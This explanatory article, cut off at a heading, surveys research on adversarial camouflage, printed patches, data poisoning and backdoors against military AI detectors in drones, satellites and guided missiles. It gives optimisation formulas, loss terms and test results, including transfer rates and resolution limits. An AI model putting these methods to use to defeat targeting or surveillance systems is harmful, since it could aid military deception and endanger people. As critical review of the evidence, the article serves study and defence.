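# Military uses of adversarial camouflage and adversarial data against AI-equipped drones, satellites and guided missiles

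## What the proposals are and how military image recognition works

Armed forces use artificial intelligence (AI) to find vehicles, aircraft and people in the images that drones, satellites and weapons collect. The software sometimes makes mistakes that no human observer would make, and researchers have learned how to cause such mistakes on purpose. Adversarial camouflage is a pattern for a vehicle, aircraft or person, computed to fool image-recognition software rather than people. Adversarial data is a broader term for any image, signal or record that someone alters or plants so that an AI model misreads it or learns the wrong thing from it.

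In MIT Technology Review's *Military artificial intelligence can be easily and dangerously fooled* (2019), the journalist Will Knight described three possible military uses. An army might paint its tanks and planes so that the software behind drones and satellites misses them. It might feed misleading input to an AI-guided missile, making it lose its target or even turn towards the side that fired it. It might also insert false information into the enemy's intelligence software to conceal a planned attack or draw troops into a trap. Knight called the military applications obvious, but he reported no case of an army carrying one out.

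### From sensor to decision

Image recognition begins with a sensor, which can be an ordinary camera, a thermal camera or a radar. The sensor produces a grid of numbers. A detector, an AI model that finds objects in images, takes this grid and returns a list of boxes, each with a label such as "tank" and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1. The score is higher when the pixels in the box more closely match patterns the model learned from its training images. The system's designers choose a threshold, and the software discards every box that scores below it.

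Suppose the threshold is 0.5 and a parked tank scores 0.9. A pattern that lowers the score to 0.49 is enough to remove the tank from the list, even if it doesn't make the tank resemble something else, such as a bush. The designers could lower the threshold to 0.3 to detect the tank again, but the system would also mistake more sheds and farm machinery for targets. Every threshold is therefore a compromise between missed targets (false negatives) and false alarms (false positives). Detections that pass the threshold go either to a person for review or directly to a machine that acts on them.

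Some drones carry the whole chain on board. The Ukrainian company The Fourth Law makes a small attack drone, the Lupynis-10-TFL-1, which dozens of Ukrainian units use, according to NPR's *How AI drones are influencing the course of the Ukraine war* (2026). Its onboard computer takes control for the last 500 metres of the flight. UA.NEWS's *Ukrainian Kolibri FPV drones have been equipped with an artificial intelligence module* relays the maker's account of a comparable system. The module draws a rectangle around each possible target, including some that the pilot might have missed, and distinguishes classes of vehicle. Once the pilot confirms the attack, the drone homes in by itself, even if jamming cuts the radio link. The Kyiv Independent's *AI drones in Ukraine* reported in 2025 that full autonomy remained well out of reach, partly because a small drone can carry only a modest computer.

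Computers on the ground can process images from satellites and high-flying aircraft, but the volume of images makes this difficult. The US military's Project Maven was already applying AI to aerial imagery by 2019. *Operational Feasibility of Adversarial Attacks Against Artificial Intelligence* (2022), by Zhang, Hartnett and colleagues at the American research institute RAND, illustrates the process more fully with a hypothetical scenario. A force searches for one valuable enemy object using optical cameras, intercepted signals and synthetic aperture radar (radar that builds an image from many echoes collected along a flight path). AI models process each stream, and a fusion system then compares their detections to assess whether the object is really there. Analysts can look at only a small percentage of the incoming data, so they review the positive detections.

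A guided weapon carries the chain in its seeker, the sensor and software with which it finds or follows a target. The analyst Oleksii Hetman described the loop for drones in UNN's *Without GPS and constant communication*, an article on AI in drones and missiles: the computer takes images from a camera, compares them with examples that someone loaded beforehand, and adjusts the engines or control surfaces to keep the weapon on course for the target. (Some missiles use scene matching instead, and compare the view with a stored reference image of the ground.)

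How much a detector's error matters depends on whether a person can catch it. A drone pilot watching the video can still notice a tank that the software failed to mark. An analyst who receives only positive detections never sees the image of the missed tank. Once a weapon has lost the link to its operator and is steering itself, no one can notice the error.

### How a turtle became a rifle

A model learns through small adjustments to its internal numbers that bring its answers closer to the correct labels. An attacker can use the same mathematics to adjust the image instead, until the model gives a wrong answer. An input deliberately altered to cause such an error is called an adversarial example. Two research groups independently found an effective way to compute these inputs in 2013, according to the US standards agency's guide to attacks on machine learning (NIST, 2025).

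Early adversarial examples usually stopped working when someone photographed the altered image from another angle or in different light, which seemed to protect real systems. *Synthesizing Robust Adversarial Examples* (Athalye, Engstrom and colleagues, 2017) showed that this protection was much weaker than it seemed, using a 3D-printed turtle that people still recognized as a turtle but a widely used image-recognition model classified as a rifle.

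Their method, expectation over transformation, computes a pattern for a whole range of views at once. The computer renders the turtle again and again at random distances and rotations, with random lighting, camera noise and printing errors, and after each batch it shifts the colours in whatever direction makes "rifle" more probable on average. Formally, it looks for the colouring x′ that maximises

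$$\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[\log P(y\mid t(x'))\big]-\lambda\,\mathbb{E}_{t\sim T}\big[d(t(x'),t(x))\big]$$

where x is the turtle's original colouring, t is one random view out of the range T, y is the false label, and d measures the visible difference between the altered and the original turtle. The number λ sets the price of that difference. With a high λ the turtle stays ordinary to the eye but may not work; with a low λ it works more reliably and looks stranger.

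The model labelled the printed turtle a rifle in 82 of 100 photographs taken from many viewpoints, gave it another wrong label in 16, and labelled it correctly in 2. It recognised an untreated print every time. The team treated a baseball in the same way, and the model gave it the chosen false label in 59 of 100 photographs.

This is strong evidence that a printed object can mislead a model from nearly any side, but weaker evidence about tanks. The team had complete access to the model, which was a classifier that gives one label to a whole picture. A drone that has to find a vehicle in a field needs a detector. NIST describes detectors as harder to attack because the attacker has to defeat many candidate boxes at different scales.

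The same gap affects the adversarial patch, a bounded printed or painted pattern that makes a model err when it appears in view. *Adversarial Patch* (Brown et al., 2017) introduced it as a sticker that an attacker can place anywhere in a scene, without knowing the lighting or camera angle, to make a classifier ignore everything else and report an object the attacker has chosen. Patches appeal to military users because they take much less work than a new skin for a whole vehicle. But *On Physical Adversarial Patches for Object Detection* (2019) points out that the attack works partly because a classifier gives only one label, which a strong enough patch can determine, while a detector can still box the tank as well as the patch.

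### What the attacker has to know

Athalye's team carried out a white-box attack, one that its designers base on full knowledge of the target model. In a black-box attack they have none, or at most the chance to submit images and read the answers. An attacker without the target model usually trains a substitute, computes a pattern against that, and hopes for transfer, which is the success of a pattern designed on one model against another. (The word also covers the step from a digital pattern to a printed one.)

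Zhang and colleagues measured how much less effective an attack becomes when the attacker knows less about the target model. They trained a small network to sort a standard set of simple images, which it did with 73 per cent accuracy, and then attacked it digitally under five assumptions. The attack cut accuracy to 8 per cent when the attacker had perfect knowledge, and to 10 per cent when the attacker had the training data and the model's design but not its final parameters. Accuracy fell to 16 per cent when the attacker had only the data, 15 per cent with only the design, and 18 per cent with neither.

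Keeping the model secret improved the defender's result by ten percentage points, but the model was useless either way. The researchers warn against reading these figures as rates for military systems. They used a toy model, and their attack altered pixels directly, which no one can do to a remote camera's image by painting a truck. Still, the result weakens the claim that an enemy who has never seen a model cannot attack it.

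Another way to fool a classifier is to query it repeatedly and study its responses. Breaking Defense (2019) warned that an adversary who can observe enough of an AI system's inputs and outputs can work out what the algorithm does, and NIST reports that recent methods typically need fewer than 1,000 queries to evade a classifier. This works against a commercial service on the internet, but a tank crew probably could not submit 1,000 test images to an enemy drone and read back the scores.

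Capturing a system that holds the model is more plausible, as Marcus Comiter argued in *Attacking Artificial Intelligence* (2019), a policy report from Harvard's Belfer Center and the most systematic of the early statements. He noted that armies routinely lose equipment, and that battlefield systems increasingly keep their models on the device because they cannot rely on a link to a data centre. A drone that steers itself for the last 500 metres is one such system. Whoever found it would still have to extract the model from the wreck before the manufacturer changed it.

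### What each use would require

To hide an object, the attacker alters only its own property, using paint or a printed sheet. Much of the idea's appeal is that it needs no spy or break-in. The attacker must still know which sensor it faces and roughly what kind of model processes the sensor's images. The printed colours must closely match the computed ones and stay that way through dust and rain. The pattern must also be coarse enough for the camera to pick up. Ground sample distance is the width of ground covered by one pixel of an overhead image. At 30 centimetres, a vehicle 3 metres wide is ten pixels across, and any detail finer than a pixel blurs into its surroundings. The pattern also has to keep working for as long as the object is being watched, since a drone that films for a minute gives its detector hundreds of chances to recognise the object.

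Comiter's Belfer Center report treated hiding attacks as a threat, but also proposed that the United States develop them against its rivals' automated systems, as a modern counterpart to radar jamming. *Hacking AI*, a 2020 primer from CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, agreed that the techniques could work well against adversaries, but judged that the benefits of using them often do not outweigh the drawbacks.

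Blinding a missile is a harder form of hiding. Whoever designs the pattern must know the seeker's sensor and the missile's direction of approach, and the pattern has to keep working as the target grows, within seconds, from a few pixels to most of the frame. Redirecting the missile, a possibility Knight rightly qualified with "perhaps", is harder still. Something else in the seeker's view has to score as the target, and higher than the real one, at the moment the software selects what to hit.

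*First, Manage Security Threats to Machine Learning*, by the RAND researchers Waltzman and Szayna (2019), comes closest to a worked-out case of redirected fire. It describes an imagined American tank brigade with a computer-vision targeting system and drones for scouts. The enemy leads the system to mistake grenade flashes for cannon fire, and the crews shoot at their own comrades two miles away. Waltzman and Szayna adapted the story from a real event in which the tanks had no such system and people made the error themselves. The story involves only flashes, not a computed pattern, but it illustrates the paper's point that an attacker can deceive a learning system by exposing it to the right inputs, without gaining access to it.

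"Adversarial data" could also mean a digital intrusion, in which the attacker alters the pixels between the sensor and the model. Zhang and colleagues reasonably set this possibility aside, because an enemy already inside the network can do more destructive things than alter images.

The commentaries tend to use "poisoning" for two different operations. One is feeding false reports or images to a model already in use, which is ordinary deception aimed at a machine. The other, data poisoning in the strict sense, happens earlier, when the attacker places false or altered items in the data from which a model learns. Comiter's Belfer Center report gives the example of a military that trains a system to detect enemy aircraft, while the enemy corrupts the training data so that the system fails to recognise certain types. The enemy might break into the data store and change labels, or plant images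 in public sources from which the military collects. It might also behave misleadingly while the military is gathering data, which requires no intrusion. Comiter worried most about shared datasets. Good military images are expensive to collect and label, so many programmes will reuse the same ones, and a single corruption would then spread to every model trained on them.

A backdoor is a poisoned behaviour that appears only when the input contains a chosen trigger, such as a particular marking on a roof. NIST notes that it requires control over both some of the training data and the later image. Painting the roof is easier than getting false items into the training data, which is the hard part of any poisoning plan. The attacker then depends on those items passing quality checks and on nobody retraining the model on clean data before the attack.

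### Computed patterns and older kinds of deception

Much of what passes for adversarial camouflage belongs to the older military tradition of hiding things and building fakes. Ordinary camouflage breaks up an outline or matches a background, which hampers both people and software. A decoy imitates a real target. Comiter compares adversarial attacks to the inflatable tanks that helped persuade German commanders in 1944 to expect an Allied landing at Calais. He argues that the German analysts had the same weakness as today's AI because they too were matching patterns. The comparison is imperfect because the inflatable tanks did look like tanks, so an analyst who reported tanks was reading the photograph correctly. A person looking at the turtle would not have reported a rifle, as the software did.

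Improvised visual disruption is a separate category. It uses paint or objects that are meant to confuse image recognition but are not known to have been computed against any model, such as the tyres placed on aircraft wings and the stripes painted on trucks in the war in Ukraine. It can work because a model is reliable only on images that resemble its training data. An aircraft with tyres on its wings may be unlike those images, or "out of distribution", and so more likely to be misread. But the person who lays out the tyres has not calculated their effect on the model and cannot predict it.

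Real attackers may well choose simple methods. NIST cites a study of a commercial detector for fraudulent web pages, in which researchers found about 100 adversarial examples among 4,600 images that the system had marked as uncertain. The attackers had made them by cropping, masking or blurring, without optimising against a model. Zhang and colleagues similarly found that conventional techniques for military hiding are often cheaper and more effective than computed camouflage. An improvised method that succeeds is therefore poor evidence for computed camouflage and, if anything, reduces the need for it.

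A computed pattern can be invisible to a person in an image file, where an attacker can change every pixel by a tiny amount, but seldom on a physical object. The camera loses fine detail, so the marks have to be larger, and Athalye and colleagues found that a pattern generally needs bigger changes to work across a wider range of views. The turtle's markings blended into its shell, but a pattern that has to work from a moving aircraft, across heights, angles and weather, will tend to be bold. A soldier who sees the vehicle will still recognize it as a vehicle and will notice the odd paint at once.

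The philosopher David Danks made this the centre of *How Adversarial Attacks Could Destabilize Military AI Systems* (2020), a commentary written for the Washington think tank CNAS and published in full by IEEE Spectrum. He argued that such attacks rarely fool people, so having a human work alongside the machine is a good defence where possible. He doubted that it is possible in surveillance, because there is too much data for people to check and because some sensors now do part of the analysis themselves and pass on only what seems unusual. The original image may therefore no longer exist when an analyst wants to see it. Danks worried less about attacks that fool a weapon than about commanders making sound decisions based on false information, including decisions about nuclear weapons.

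### Kinds of evidence

Evidence about these proposals comes from different kinds of study, and people often quote a result of one kind as if it were another. Digital tests, in which researchers alter image files and run a model on them, can show that a harmful pattern exists for that model, but they leave out the effects of printing, weather and the camera. *Empirical Evaluation of Physical Adversarial Patch Attacks Against Overhead Object Detection Models* (Hartnett, Zhang and colleagues, 2022) reports tests of patches that were printed, placed in a real scene and photographed. Such trials show whether a pattern still works at different distances and angles and after losing colour, though the researchers, rather than an enemy, choose the model. Radar and infrared sensors need separate studies because paint that changes a photograph may have no effect on a radar echo or a heat image.

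Simulations of weapon guidance test whether a wrong detection box would make the weapon miss its target, but they are only as good as their model of the weapon. Photographs from the war in Ukraine show what soldiers put on their vehicles, such as stripes, but not which software the vehicles faced or whether the stripes made any difference. Poisoning experiments measure how much bad data it takes to spoil a model, but they usually assume the attacker already has access to the data, which a real enemy would first have to gain. Official assessments cover cost and opportunity, which laboratory papers often skip, but they include little testing of their own. For example, Zhang and colleagues say they tried only a few of the many possible combinations of model and attack.

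## Patterns tested on digital images

Researchers usually design an adversarial pattern on a computer and test it first on existing photographs. These tests cost little and let researchers measure exactly how far a detector's scores fall. Most of the impressive numbers about adversarial camouflage come from such tests.

### How software computes a pattern

Adhikari, den Hollander and colleagues at TNO, the Dutch applied-research institute, tried to hide parked aircraft from the detectors that process drone footage (*Adversarial Patch Camouflage Against Aerial Detection*, 2020). A net large enough to cover an aircraft is hard to put up quickly and may still show the outline. The team reasoned that a small patch on top of the aircraft might work instead, if it kept the detector from reporting the aircraft to the operator.

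The software begins with a patch of random colours and a collection of aerial photographs in which people have marked every aircraft. It resizes the patch to suit each aircraft, turns it to a random angle, adds noise, changes the contrast and pastes it on, much as the designers of the turtle varied their views. The detector then processes the pictures and returns its scores. The software works backwards through the detector's calculations to find whether a little more red, green or blue in each pixel of the patch would lower those scores. It adjusts the pixels, leaving the detector unchanged, and moves on to the next batch of photographs. TNO went through its photographs 200 times for each patch, which took about 30 hours on one gaming graphics card.

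At every step the software tries to reduce a single number:

$$L=\alpha L_{nps}+\beta L_{tv}+L_{obj}$$

The last term, $L_{obj}$, hides the aircraft from the detector. TNO attacked a detector of the YOLO family, which proposes many boxes for each picture and gives each box an objectness score, an estimate of the chance that it holds an object of any kind. $L_{obj}$ is the highest of these scores. The software lowers the highest score because one remaining box is enough to reveal the aircraft. Once a different box has the highest score, the software lowers that one.

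The other two terms are penalties that keep the patch printable. In their usual form they are

$$L_{nps}=\sum_{p}\min_{c\in C}|p-c|,\qquad L_{tv}=\sum_{i,j}\sqrt{(p_{i,j}-p_{i+1,j})^2+(p_{i,j}-p_{i,j+1})^2}$$

$L_{nps}$, the non-printability score, measures how far the colour of each patch pixel p is from the nearest colour in C, a list of colours a printer can produce. $L_{tv}$, the total variation, adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels, so it is higher for a rough, speckled patch than for a smooth one. Without these penalties, the software could choose colours that only a screen can show and scatter them as pixel-sized specks, which a distant camera would average into grey. The numbers α and β set the weight of each penalty. More weight makes the patch easier to print and photograph but usually weakens the attack.

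Objects in aerial photographs can point in any direction, so TNO rotated its patches by random angles across the full 360 degrees while designing them. The finished patches consist mostly of rings. Rotating a flat patch imitates the view of a satellite or drone looking straight down, but not that of a drone off to one side, from which the patch would look squashed or disappear behind an engine. Simulating the side view requires a three-dimensional model of the object, which some later teams have used.

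### Patches on parked aircraft

TNO took its pictures from DOTA, a public collection of about 2,800 images from Google Earth and satellites, and cut them into tiles. It computed the patches on 2,200 tiles showing aircraft and tested them on another 850. The detector was YOLOv2, an already old model whose designers had released a successor in 2018.

The team reported average precision (AP). Researchers calculate it by lowering the confidence threshold step by step and recording precision (the share of the detector's boxes that are right) and recall (the share of real objects it has found). AP averages precision over all levels of recall, so a detector that finds every object without a false alarm scores 100 per cent. TNO counted the aircraft that the detector had found in the untouched pictures as the real objects, so the starting score was 100 per cent by definition.

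Any patch covers part of the aircraft, which can itself lower AP, so TNO also pasted on patches of random noise to represent a piece of camouflage net. The fair measure of a computed patch is how much more it lowers AP than random noise does.

| Patch | Width and height, as a share of the aircraft's box | AP with random noise | AP with computed pattern |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large, on top | 20% | 52.3% | 5.6% |
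| Small, on top | 10% | 94.0% | 37.8% |
| Large, beside the aircraft | 20% | 99.0% | 83.3% |

The large patch had the strongest effect. With the threshold set so that four in five detections were correct, the detector found no aircraft. But noise of the same size halved the score on its own. The small patch is better evidence that the computed pattern matters, because it covered only 1 per cent of the box and noise in the same place had almost no effect.

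When the team steered the software towards duller colours to make the patch less noticeable, most of the effect disappeared. Two small patches worked no better than one. A patch computed at the large size but applied at the small size lowered AP by 23.6 points more than noise did, compared with 56 points for a patch computed at the small size. Laying the patch beside the aircraft would be the most convenient arrangement, but it was the least effective of those in the table.

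*Benchmarking Adversarial Patch Against Aerial Detection* (2022) later reported more success with placement. Its patch works from outside the target and lowered average precision by up to 88 per cent in white-box tests and up to 85 per cent in black-box tests.

TNO had not printed its patch, but it expected a printed one to have a similar effect because others had printed patches that worked against person detectors. However, a person in front of a surveillance camera is much closer, and takes up much more of the image, than an aircraft seen from a drone.

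### Range, heading and sensor

*Adversarial AI image perturbation attack invariant to object scale and type*, a 2024 paper by van Lier, den Hollander and Kuijf, also at TNO, again examined how sensitive an attack is to conditions. This time the pattern was a faint overlay on the whole camera frame. It could change each pixel by at most 8 of 255 brightness levels, which an untrained viewer would probably miss. Such an overlay can't be painted on a tank, so the attacker would need access to the camera or its data stream, as well as the detector's parameters to compute the overlay. Van Lier and colleagues call a successful attack of this kind generally improbable, given the security of military systems.

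The footage came from a public database of nine vehicles, including a T-72 tank, a BMP-2 fighting vehicle, a pickup truck and an SUV. Each drove in a circle 100 metres across, and the team used only footage from distances of 1,000 to 4,500 metres. The team trained YOLOv3 to detect the vehicles and computed an overlay from daytime infrared video at 1,500 metres only. At the seven other distances, the detector's mean AP fell from 55 to 7 per cent. The abstract gives a median fall of more than 95 per cent, but the median of the results for the separate distances is about 90 per cent. The smallest fall was 78 per cent, at 2,500 metres. Random noise of the same strength had almost no effect, and the overlay lowered the score by only 16 per cent when its pixels were shuffled, so the arrangement of the pixels mattered.

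An overlay computed on just the BMP-2 and the SUV also worked on the other seven vehicles, with average falls of 97 per cent in daytime infrared, 87 per cent in night-time infrared and 75 per cent in visible light.

The evidence on heading and position is weaker than the paper suggests. The vehicle drove in a circle, so the team computed the overlay using every heading. It never held one back to test the overlay on it, and it reported no separate results for different vehicle positions in the frame.

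The attack weakened far more when the sensor changed than when the range changed. The daytime infrared overlay lowered the score by 39 per cent on night-time infrared and by 29 per cent on visible light. The visible-light overlay lowered it by only 7 per cent on daytime infrared and 2 per cent on night-time infrared. However, each sensor had a separately trained detector, so the experiment does not show whether the change of sensor or the change of detector weakened the attack.

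### How much secrecy is worth

An attacker who is wrong about the sensor or the model may thus lose most of the effect. That seems to conflict with the toy experiment by Zhang and colleagues, in which an attacker with full knowledge of the classifier did only ten percentage points better than one with none. When they blurred the pictures used to train the uninformed attacker's substitute model, to imitate a different camera, the classifier's accuracy under attack rose by only two points, to 20 per cent.

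The image set, CIFAR-10, explains much of this result. It consists of photographs 32 pixels on a side, each showing something from one of ten categories, such as frogs or trucks. Random guessing would be right 10 per cent of the time. Once an attack had cut accuracy to 18 per cent, it could fall little further, so the experiment could not have shown a large advantage for the better-informed attacker.

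The attacker could also easily build a good substitute for the network. It knew the ten labels, and in the version where it had the training data but not the network's design, it guessed the right type of model but gave it 32 hidden layers instead of 64. Someone attacking a military detector would have to guess the classes, the sensor, the resolution and the type of model, and would be trying to hide a small object in a large scene.

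The ten-point gap is therefore very weak evidence of how large the gap would be for a real detector, and Zhang and colleagues recommend that the US Defense Department repeat the measurement on the models it uses.

### Finding the patch instead of the vehicle

A bold patch that hides a vehicle from one detector may make it easier for another to find. Van Etten (2022), in *The Weaknesses of Adversarial Camouflage in Overhead Imagery*, pasted ten published patches, including some of TNO's, on satellite images and trained a detector to find them. On new images, the detector had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall, of 0.999 out of 1. The test was easy because the detector had trained on the same ten patches, but any defender could copy a published patch and do the same.

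Van Etten, who worked at IQT Labs, then tried to design patches that would be harder to find. The test used VisDrone, a set of drone images taken at widely varying heights and angles and in different lighting, in which the typical labelled object is 34 pixels across. Before any attack, a detector trained on buses, cars, trucks and vans scored an average F1 of 0.55 on these images. Van Etten computed 24 patches of differing size, colour and transparency, some to prevent detection and others to change the label, for instance from car to truck.

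On average, the patches lowered the vehicle score from 0.55 to 0.38. A second detector, trained on ten of the patches, found the patches with an average F1 of 0.68. In 19 of the 24 cases, the patch was easier to find than an undisguised vehicle. Larger and more opaque patches hid the vehicle better but were easier to spot. Van Etten concluded that a designer who wants true camouflage should put stealth first.

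Two black-and-white patches were exceptions. The better one lowered the vehicle score to 0.25, the lowest of any patch, and the patch detector scored only 0.13 on it. Van Etten suspected that the detector missed these two because they looked unlike the ten it was trained on. If so, training it on a few similar patches would probably remove their advantage, but the defender would have to anticipate such designs.

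There are two reasons to treat the hiding scores with caution. Van Etten compared patched vehicles with bare ones but, unlike TNO, did not use random noise as a control, so part of the fall in detection may come from simply covering the vehicle. Also, 22 of the 24 patches were semi-transparent, and the software blended them with the vehicle's own pixels, which paint doesn't do. A painter could copy the blended colours for one car, but the same patch would need different paint on the next.

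### Patterns for human eyes as well

People notice bold patches too, but TNO's dull patch and Van Etten's faint ones suggest that less conspicuous patterns are less effective. Several teams have since tried to avoid this trade-off. Four papers from 2026 take quite different approaches and use the word "natural" loosely.

*Structured Adversarial Camouflage via Voronoi Diagrams* (2026), from the German research organisation Fraunhofer, describes the patterns closest to existing military practice. They are for clothing, not vehicles. A Voronoi diagram starts with coloured points scattered over a sheet. Every spot on the sheet takes the colour of the nearest point, which produces a mosaic of angular cells much like the "splinter" camouflage that armies already use. The designer chooses the colours in advance from a woodland, desert, urban or similar palette, and the software can only move the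 points. With 256 points, it adjusts 512 numbers, two coordinates for each point, compared with nearly 200,000 for an unconstrained pattern of the same size.

A strict nearest-point rule would make colours jump abruptly as the points move, and the software could not work out which way to move them. The method therefore blends the colours slightly:

$$f(p)=\sum_i w_i(p)\,c_i,\qquad w_i(p)=\frac{e^{-d_i(p)/\tau}}{\sum_k e^{-d_k(p)/\tau}}$$

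Here $d_i(p)$ is the distance from pixel p to point i, $c_i$ is that point's colour, and τ controls the blending. When τ is close to zero, the nearest point has nearly all the weight and the cells have sharp edges.

The team computed its patterns against YOLOv10 and dressed computer-generated people in them. For a strict comparison, it also used random Voronoi patterns in the same colours and style. AP was between 59 and 70 per cent with the random patterns, depending on the palette, and between 26 and 29 per cent with the computed ones. Coverage mattered a lot, because AP fell by only 2 to 6 points when the team pasted the pattern on people as a square. Recolouring a finished pattern with another palette removed almost all the benefit, so an army could not simply reprint a woodland pattern in desert colours. Brightening a single dark green raised AP by about 17 points in one test, which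 suggests that fading and dust could weaken the effect. The team calls the patterns indistinguishable from ordinary Voronoi patterns to a human observer, but reports no test with people and leaves printing for later work.

Yan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *VFACamou*, also designed clothing, in their case to hide the wearer from a drone. They put the pattern on a three-dimensional human figure and varied the figure's pose, size and lighting. One penalty pulled the colours towards military greens, yellows and greys, and another kept local contrast near a chosen level. Faster R-CNN, the older detector they had used to compute the pattern, missed the person in 93 per cent of cases, compared with 59 per cent when the pattern was not trained at several sizes.

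Results on other detectors varied widely. A pattern computed on YOLOv8 hid the person from YOLOv8 in 67 per cent of cases but from YOLOv9 in only 14 per cent, a much larger gap than in Zhang's experiment. The team did not report how often the detectors missed someone in ordinary clothes. That rate is probably low for Faster R-CNN, which missed the person in fewer than 3 per cent of cases with one older pattern, but it is hard to guess for the other detectors. The simulated camera also stayed between 2 and 18 degrees above the horizontal, so the scores do not cover a drone overhead. The evidence for concealment from human eyes is a colour-similarity score, which rose from 64 to 75 per cent when the team switched on the penalties, but someone whose clothes match a forest in colour can still be recognisable as a person.

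For *Unnoticed Yet Effective*, presented at the AI conference AAAI, Xie, Ruan and colleagues (2026) asked twenty volunteers to rate how natural camouflaged vehicles looked in a driving simulator. GPT-4o, a commercial model that can interpret pictures, gave similar ratings when it had careful instructions, so the team used 5,000 of its ratings to train a small scoring model. Their software first computes a paint scheme that matches the surroundings, then changes it to mislead detectors while the scoring model penalises anything that looks odd. When the pattern covered the whole vehicle, it had the following effect on AP.

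| Detector | Unaltered vehicle | Matched to surroundings only | Matched and adversarial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faster R-CNN | 47.9% | 24.7% | 13.7% |
| YOLOv8 | 55.6% | 45.2% | 21.8% |
| Co-DETR | 59.6% | 54.0% | 27.7% |
| GroundingDINO | 60.6% | 34.1% | 12.0% |

The middle column gives the results for ordinary camouflage, which accounts for more than half of the total fall for Faster R-CNN and GroundingDINO. An adversarial pattern added much more against YOLOv8 and Co-DETR.

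Xie's team also measured the trade-off between evading detection and looking natural. With no penalties for looking strange, the pattern cut Co-DETR's AP to 12 per cent, but GPT-4o rated the vehicle's naturalness at only 3.8 out of 10. The team's preferred settings gave an AP of 28 per cent and a rating of 5.9. When the team forced the pattern to match the surroundings very closely, AP rose to 54 per cent, little better for the attacker than leaving the vehicle unaltered. The only physical test, which used a paper print of the pattern stuck to a toy truck, weakened the claim that the method balances the two aims. YOLOv8 gave the patterned truck a score of 0.84, higher than the 0.74 it gave the plain one, although GroundingDINO's score fell.

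Fang, Gong and colleagues (2026), in *In-the-Wild Camouflage Attack on Vehicle Detectors through Controllable Image Editing*, tested vehicles in real aerial photographs, which none of the other three teams did. The project, at Carnegie Mellon University, had funding from the US Army Research Laboratory. The photographs show cars in New Zealand at 12.5 centimetres per pixel. The team trained an image generator to restyle each vehicle to match the ground around it or to resemble something typical of the scene, such as a field or a tree. Matching the ground cut average precision (AP) from 98 to 18 per cent for Faster R-CNN and from 98 to 14 per cent for ViTDet, a newer detector. Against earlier patch methods, both detectors still scored 89 per cent or more.

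In a comparison with two earlier methods, people judged that Fang's version matched the reference area best in 53 per cent of cases when the reference was the nearby ground, and in 85 per cent when it was a typical feature of the scene. But the generator made a new paint job for every photograph, suited to that picture and viewpoint, whereas a real car has one paint job that people and cameras see from all sides. Fang and co-authors acknowledge that their method does not model three-dimensional shape, material or changing viewpoint, and that matching the immediate surroundings would mean repainting a vehicle whenever it moved.

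Neither Xie nor Fang asked people to search a scene for a vehicle that might be there, as a sentry or an image analyst does. A truck can look natural and still be easy to spot. For a military user, the useful measure would be how often people miss vehicles in the same pictures shown to the detector.

### Newer detectors

Most early studies attacked detectors that few designers would choose today. In these digital tests, the patterns often worked against newer detectors too, though unevenly. ViTDet and Co-DETR are built on transformers, a type of network that relates distant parts of an image to one another. Both lost at least half of their score in tests by Fang's or Xie's team. GroundingDINO, which finds objects that the user names in words, had the largest drop of the four detectors Xie's team tested.

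Fang's team also asked multimodal language models, which answer questions about pictures, whether an aerial photograph contained a vehicle. The camouflage cut their accuracy from 96 to about 11 per cent, even though the team had designed it to fool conventional detectors rather than these models. Each photograph covered only 14 metres of ground from side to side, so the car was not tiny in the image.

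Newer YOLO versions were not consistently harder to attack. When the Fraunhofer team tested its clothing patterns on versions 9 to 12, a large variant of version 9 lost 18 points of AP on average, while a small variant lost 50. Variants of the same version can therefore differ more than two generations do. All of these models are public, and most were trained on everyday photographs. None of the teams tested a detector that an army had trained on its own images of military vehicles.

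### From a score to a hidden vehicle

Most of these tests leave out haze, glare, mud and lens blur, because the software adds the pattern after the camera has taken the picture. Zhang's team tested patches digitally against three detectors for overhead images and detection rates dropped nearly to zero, but the team had much more trouble getting the patches to work outdoors.

A score also treats every picture as a separate trial. Zhang and colleagues calculated that if a pattern defeated the detector in 99 per cent of frames, better than almost anything reported above, the detector would still identify the vehicle about once every 3.3 seconds in ordinary video, often enough for tracking software to follow it. The calculation assumes that frames are independent, but neighbouring frames look alike, so a pattern that works in one will probably work in the next, and failures will come in clusters.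 A vehicle might stay hidden for a minute and then be in plain view for ten seconds as the drone turns. Clustered and evenly spread failures can produce the same average score, although they are very different for the crew.

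## Printed patterns photographed from the air

Only the parts of a printed pattern that the camera records can mislead a detector. In *Printability-Constrained Adversarial Decals for Near-Nadir Aerial Perception*, Shrestha, Mahima and Perera (2026) computed square decals, 2 metres on a side, for the flat top of a vehicle. In an image with a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres, each decal is about 36 pixels across. At 30 centimetres, it is about 7 pixels across, which leaves little room for any pattern.

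### How distance erases a pattern

The digital version of the decal is a grid of 256 by 256 coloured squares called texels. Shrestha and colleagues calculate how many texels, counted along one side, fall into a single camera pixel:

$$\rho=\frac{Rg}{s}$$

If a decal has R texels along a side of s metres, and the ground sample distance is g metres per pixel, each pixel spans Rg/s texels in each direction. For a 2-metre decal with 256 texels along a side, a ground sample distance of 5.6 centimetres gives 256 × 0.056 / 2.0 = 7.17, so each pixel averages a block of about 7 by 7 texels into one colour. At 30 centimetres, the block is about 38 by 38.

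The camera needs at least one pixel per stripe to show a light stripe next to a dark one, so the narrowest pair it can record is 11 centimetres wide in the sharper image and 60 centimetres in the coarser one. A 2-metre panel fits about eighteen pairs at the finer resolution and three at the coarser. Haze, lens blur and video compression reduce both numbers. Shrestha's team blurred the decal by a matching amount at every step of the computation so the software could not rely on detail the camera would lose.

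Ground sample distance grows with height. For the simulated drone camera in this study, it was 5.6 centimetres at 40 metres above the ground and 8.4 centimetres at 60 metres. A longer lens would give the same values from much higher, so a height limit from one trial applies only to similar cameras. The viewing angle matters too, because a flat panel looks half as deep from 60 degrees off the vertical.

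Shrestha's team measured these effects in a computer-generated city. One of its test models, SegFormer-B0, marks the pixels that belong to a vehicle instead of drawing a box round it. The team had full access to this model while computing the decal. An attack succeeded if the marked area matched the vehicle reasonably well without the decal but not with it. With the camera almost directly overhead, the decal succeeded in 69 per cent of views from 19 to 30 metres, 18 per cent from 30 to 40 metres, 7 per cent from 40 to 50 metres and 4 per cent from higher up. Each figure comes from only 55 to 68 views of three vehicles, but the decline is steep. Across all heights, the success rate fell from 29 per cent within ten degrees of the vertical to zero beyond 60 degrees. The time of day had much less effect.

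### The Jeep trial

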